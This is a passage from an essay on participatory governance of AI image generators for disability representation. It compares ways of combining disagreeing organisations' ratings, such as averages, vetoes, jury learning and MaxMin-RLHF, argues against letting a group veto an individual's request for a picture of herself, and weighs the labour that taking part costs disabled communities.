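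Táíwò would rather build new institutions than manage who speaks in existing ones. His example is Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted that the tap water was safe. Residents worked with scientists, handed out sampling kits and proved an official report wrong. Disabled people could likewise work with engineers to run their own tests of image generators, using prompts from people no organisation had consulted. That would give them evidence a company couldn't easily ignore, though the company wouldn't have to act on it.

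### One picture, two ratings

Two disability organisations can disagree about a picture without either making a factual mistake. Suppose a generator draws a woman in a wheelchair on a seaside promenade, with a friend pushing her and both of them laughing, and two organisations rate the picture out of 5. One, whose members mostly propel their own chairs, gives it a 2. Its members are tired of pictures in which somebody else steers, and of strangers who grab their chairs without asking. The other represents people with muscle-wasting conditions and gives it a 5. Many of its members go out with a friend pushing them, but pictures of them usually show a nurse instead.

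**An average** gives the picture 3.5. A filter that shows only pictures scored 4 or higher, like the one in the Community Scorer study, would block it. A dull picture that the organisations rated 3 and 4 would get the same average, although nobody felt strongly about it. Weighting the ratings changes the result. If the second organisation has a share *w* of the weight, the score is:

2(1 − w) + 5w = 2 + 3w

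This reaches 4 only when *w* is at least two-thirds. If the weights were based on membership, the larger organisation could win every such dispute on size alone.

**A veto** blocks any picture that either organisation rates 1 or 2, including this one. Vetoes also add up. If ten organisations each independently objected to 10% of pictures, together they would block 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A veto suits errors of fact, such as a wheelchair with no push rims that its user is shown propelling by hand, because organisations would mostly object to the same pictures. It works badly for matters of taste because it protects people who dislike a picture but not people who would miss it.

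A separate scorer for each community keeps both opinions, but the system must choose which scorer to use. The choice is easy if the prompt mentions muscular dystrophy, but the system has to guess if the prompt is only "a wheelchair user with a friend". It could use information about the user, but then a disabled user would have to disclose a diagnosis to get suitable pictures. Small communities may also have no one with time to provide several hundred ratings.

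**Letting the user choose** works well when the user has a preference. The program could ask whether the woman should push herself, use a powered chair or have a friend push her. But many users will skip the question, so the developer still needs a default. Offering a choice also doesn't stop advertisers who want the stereotype from selecting it.

When the prompt doesn't mention pushing, a mixture is probably the best default. Of every four pictures, one might show the friend pushing, two the woman propelling herself, and one a powered chair. The organisations would still have to negotiate the proportions, but they may find it easier to compromise on whether the friend pushes in one picture in four or one in ten than on whether such pictures should exist.

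### Keeping disagreement in the scorer

An ordinary scoring model predicts one rating per item for everybody. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) proposed an alternative, for rating toxic online comments rather than pictures. Its model learned to predict each annotator's rating of a comment from the text, the annotator's other ratings and the groups they belonged to. A developer then specified a jury, such as twelve people, six of them women. The system drew annotators who fitted the description, predicted their ratings and combined them into a verdict. It repeated the draw many times so that one unusual jury couldn't determine the result. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

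For the promenade picture, a jury with six people from each organisation would give an average of 3.5, and the filter would block the picture. Eight jurors from the second organisation and four from the first would give exactly 4, and the picture would pass. If the system used the median, the middle value, seven jurors from the second organisation would be enough to raise the score to 5. Jury learning leaves the dispute unsettled, but it requires the developer to write down who sits on the jury and how their ratings count, so critics can challenge a choice that an ordinary scorer hides.

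The jurors are only predictions of how real annotators would respond, so no one hears another juror's reasons or changes their mind. The real annotators may never learn how the system uses their ratings. A developer also can't include people who are missing from the data, so a jury can't have two places for people with intellectual disabilities if none of them rated anything.

Later methods for language models account for disagreement in other ways. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, trains a scorer to predict a range of likely scores instead of a single score. Such a scorer could show that the promenade picture divides people while the dull one doesn't, and a developer could send divisive pictures to a human panel. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty and colleagues, learns separate scorers for groups with different preferences and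 trains the model to do as well as possible for the least satisfied group. This method would rank a picture that both organisations rated 3 above the one they rated 2 and 5. Used alone, it could produce many inoffensive pictures that nobody loves.

In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that developers shouldn't treat a lack of consensus as a problem to fix. They point to WikiBench, a project in which Wikipedia's community curates data while preserving the uncertainty behind labels that seem agreed. They stress that the right method depends on the use. A textbook publisher with room for one picture of a wheelchair user has to choose, while a generator that makes thousands of pictures can show several kinds.

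People can also agree for a limited purpose. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news stories about gender-related violence in several languages. It reports that a project may need to limit the context and work towards a "tactical consensus" to make room for different perspectives. The two organisations could agree on pictures for a school textbook and record that they still disagree about advertisements.

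### When a rule refuses a disabled user

Suppose the woman on the promenade is real. She uploads a photograph of herself and asks for a birthday card that shows her friend pushing her along the seafront. The program refuses because the developer has adopted the first organisation's veto.

AI tools that describe the world to blind people already cause a similar problem. According to Tang and colleagues, companies' safeguards can withhold information that blind users need, such as who is in a picture or what might be dangerous in a private space. A stranger in a photograph may not want a machine to identify them, but the people who lose information are often those the tools were meant to help.

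The case for the woman's request is stronger than the case for the rule. The reasons for relying on disabled people were their knowledge, their stake in the result and their claim to represent themselves, and all three apply to her. She knows how she travels along the promenade, she loses the card if the program refuses, and the picture shows her own body. An organisation can't use those reasons to gain authority over pictures of disabled people and then ignore them when one disabled person disagrees.

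The organisation could answer that her picture affects other people. Alcoff gives a reason to take this seriously, because she holds that even people who speak only for themselves create a public image, which can affect others. If thousands of users post similar cards, strangers may conclude that wheelchair users always need pushing. But the woman could print an ordinary photograph of the same scene, and hardly anyone would think an organisation had the right to stop her. Making the picture with a generator doesn't give the organisation a stronger claim.

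There is also the practical objection that anyone can claim to be disabled, and a developer can't check without demanding medical details. The developer can avoid checking by accepting specific, non-abusive requests from anybody and applying its ordinary rules against harassment, sexual exploitation and the misuse of other people's photographs. Some non-disabled users will then get stereotyped pictures they asked for. That is a real drawback, but a smaller one than making disabled people prove they are disabled before they can have a picture of their own lives, or of their own work, as with the actor who wanted to play King Lear.

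So a group's preference about how it appears shouldn't override an individual's request for a picture of herself. The same reasoning suggests different deciders for three kinds of decision:

- **Defaults** are what the generator adds when the user hasn't specified. Disabled people's organisations should shape these, and where they disagree, the default should vary.
- **Refusals** stop a particular person from getting a particular picture. The company should decide these under rules that apply to everybody, and answer for its mistakes. Disabled people can help define abuse and hear appeals, but no single organisation should have a veto.
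- **Published images** are the responsibility of whoever publishes them. A charity that wants the promenade picture for a fundraising poster should ask wheelchair users how it will look to them, because the poster makes a public statement about people who didn't request it.

An image generator usually can't distinguish a picture meant for a birthday card from one meant for a poster, which is another reason not to put publishing standards into its refusals. An editor knows the caption, the audience and the other pictures on the page, and can drop a picture of somebody pushing a wheelchair if five others already show the same thing.

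The division is imperfect because defaults also influence what people think to ask for. Someone who has never seen a powered wheelchair in a generated picture may not request one. This is another reason the varied default matters, and organisations should be able to test whether a developer provides it.

### What taking part costs

All of these arrangements mean more work for disabled people. Three days a week for three months is about 39 working days for each project lead. A similar project with ten organisations would take about 390 working days, not counting the time of members who attended workshops or donated photographs. A large AI company can afford to pay for that time, but a small charity can't lend out its staff for free.

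Gao and colleagues describe a tension between rewarding people's work materially and turning the relationship into a transaction. Someone who takes part out of commitment to a cause may not want to feel like a contractor. But refusing to discuss money favours people who can afford to volunteer, and Táíwò expects those people to be included in the discussion already. A project can pay everyone and still let them influence its purpose.

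Looking at bad pictures is another burden, even when they aren't openly offensive. Tang and colleagues report that people who stutter can find it upsetting to annotate recordings of their own speech. In one of their projects, members of the stuttering community and allies conducted the recorded interviews, which made the work more supportive and turned it into a community activity. Gao and colleagues recommend offering different levels of involvement so that people can contribute without taking on the full emotional strain. In an image project, one person might judge pictures while another discusses written rules and never sees the worst results.

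Communities have to keep rating pictures because developers keep replacing their generators. If three developers each released two new versions a year, rating 100 pictures from each version would add 600 ratings a year for every community. Letting users personalise a generator doesn't remove this burden. Tang and colleagues warn that personal settings often require disabled people to supply samples and adjust the system themselves, which shifts the work onto them and can distract developers from fixing the general product.

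Taking part is most discouraging when the work changes nothing. According to Tang and colleagues, disabled people often only provide training data or comment on a finished system, with little influence over decisions in between. Sloane and colleagues (2022) call a related abuse *participation-washing*. As Peter and Devlin summarise it, a project presents itself as inclusive while exploiting cheap or free labelling and giving communities no meaningful say in the design.

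A consultation can be sincere and still have little effect. Peter and Devlin cite an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for Anthropic's language models. Anthropic acknowledged that the public's principles overlapped little with its own, but adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. A company may have good reasons to reject a proposal, but before people give up their time, they need to know whether it is only asking for advice or promising to follow it.

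An organisation can ask the developer for a written agreement before it rates anything. The agreement could list which defaults the developer is willing to change, set a date for the developer's reply and require reasons for each recommendation it rejects. It could also include payment for another round of ratings when the generator changes, and let the organisation withdraw its name if the developer ignores the results. A developer that refuses all of these terms may still get useful ratings, but the organisation would have little reason to provide them.
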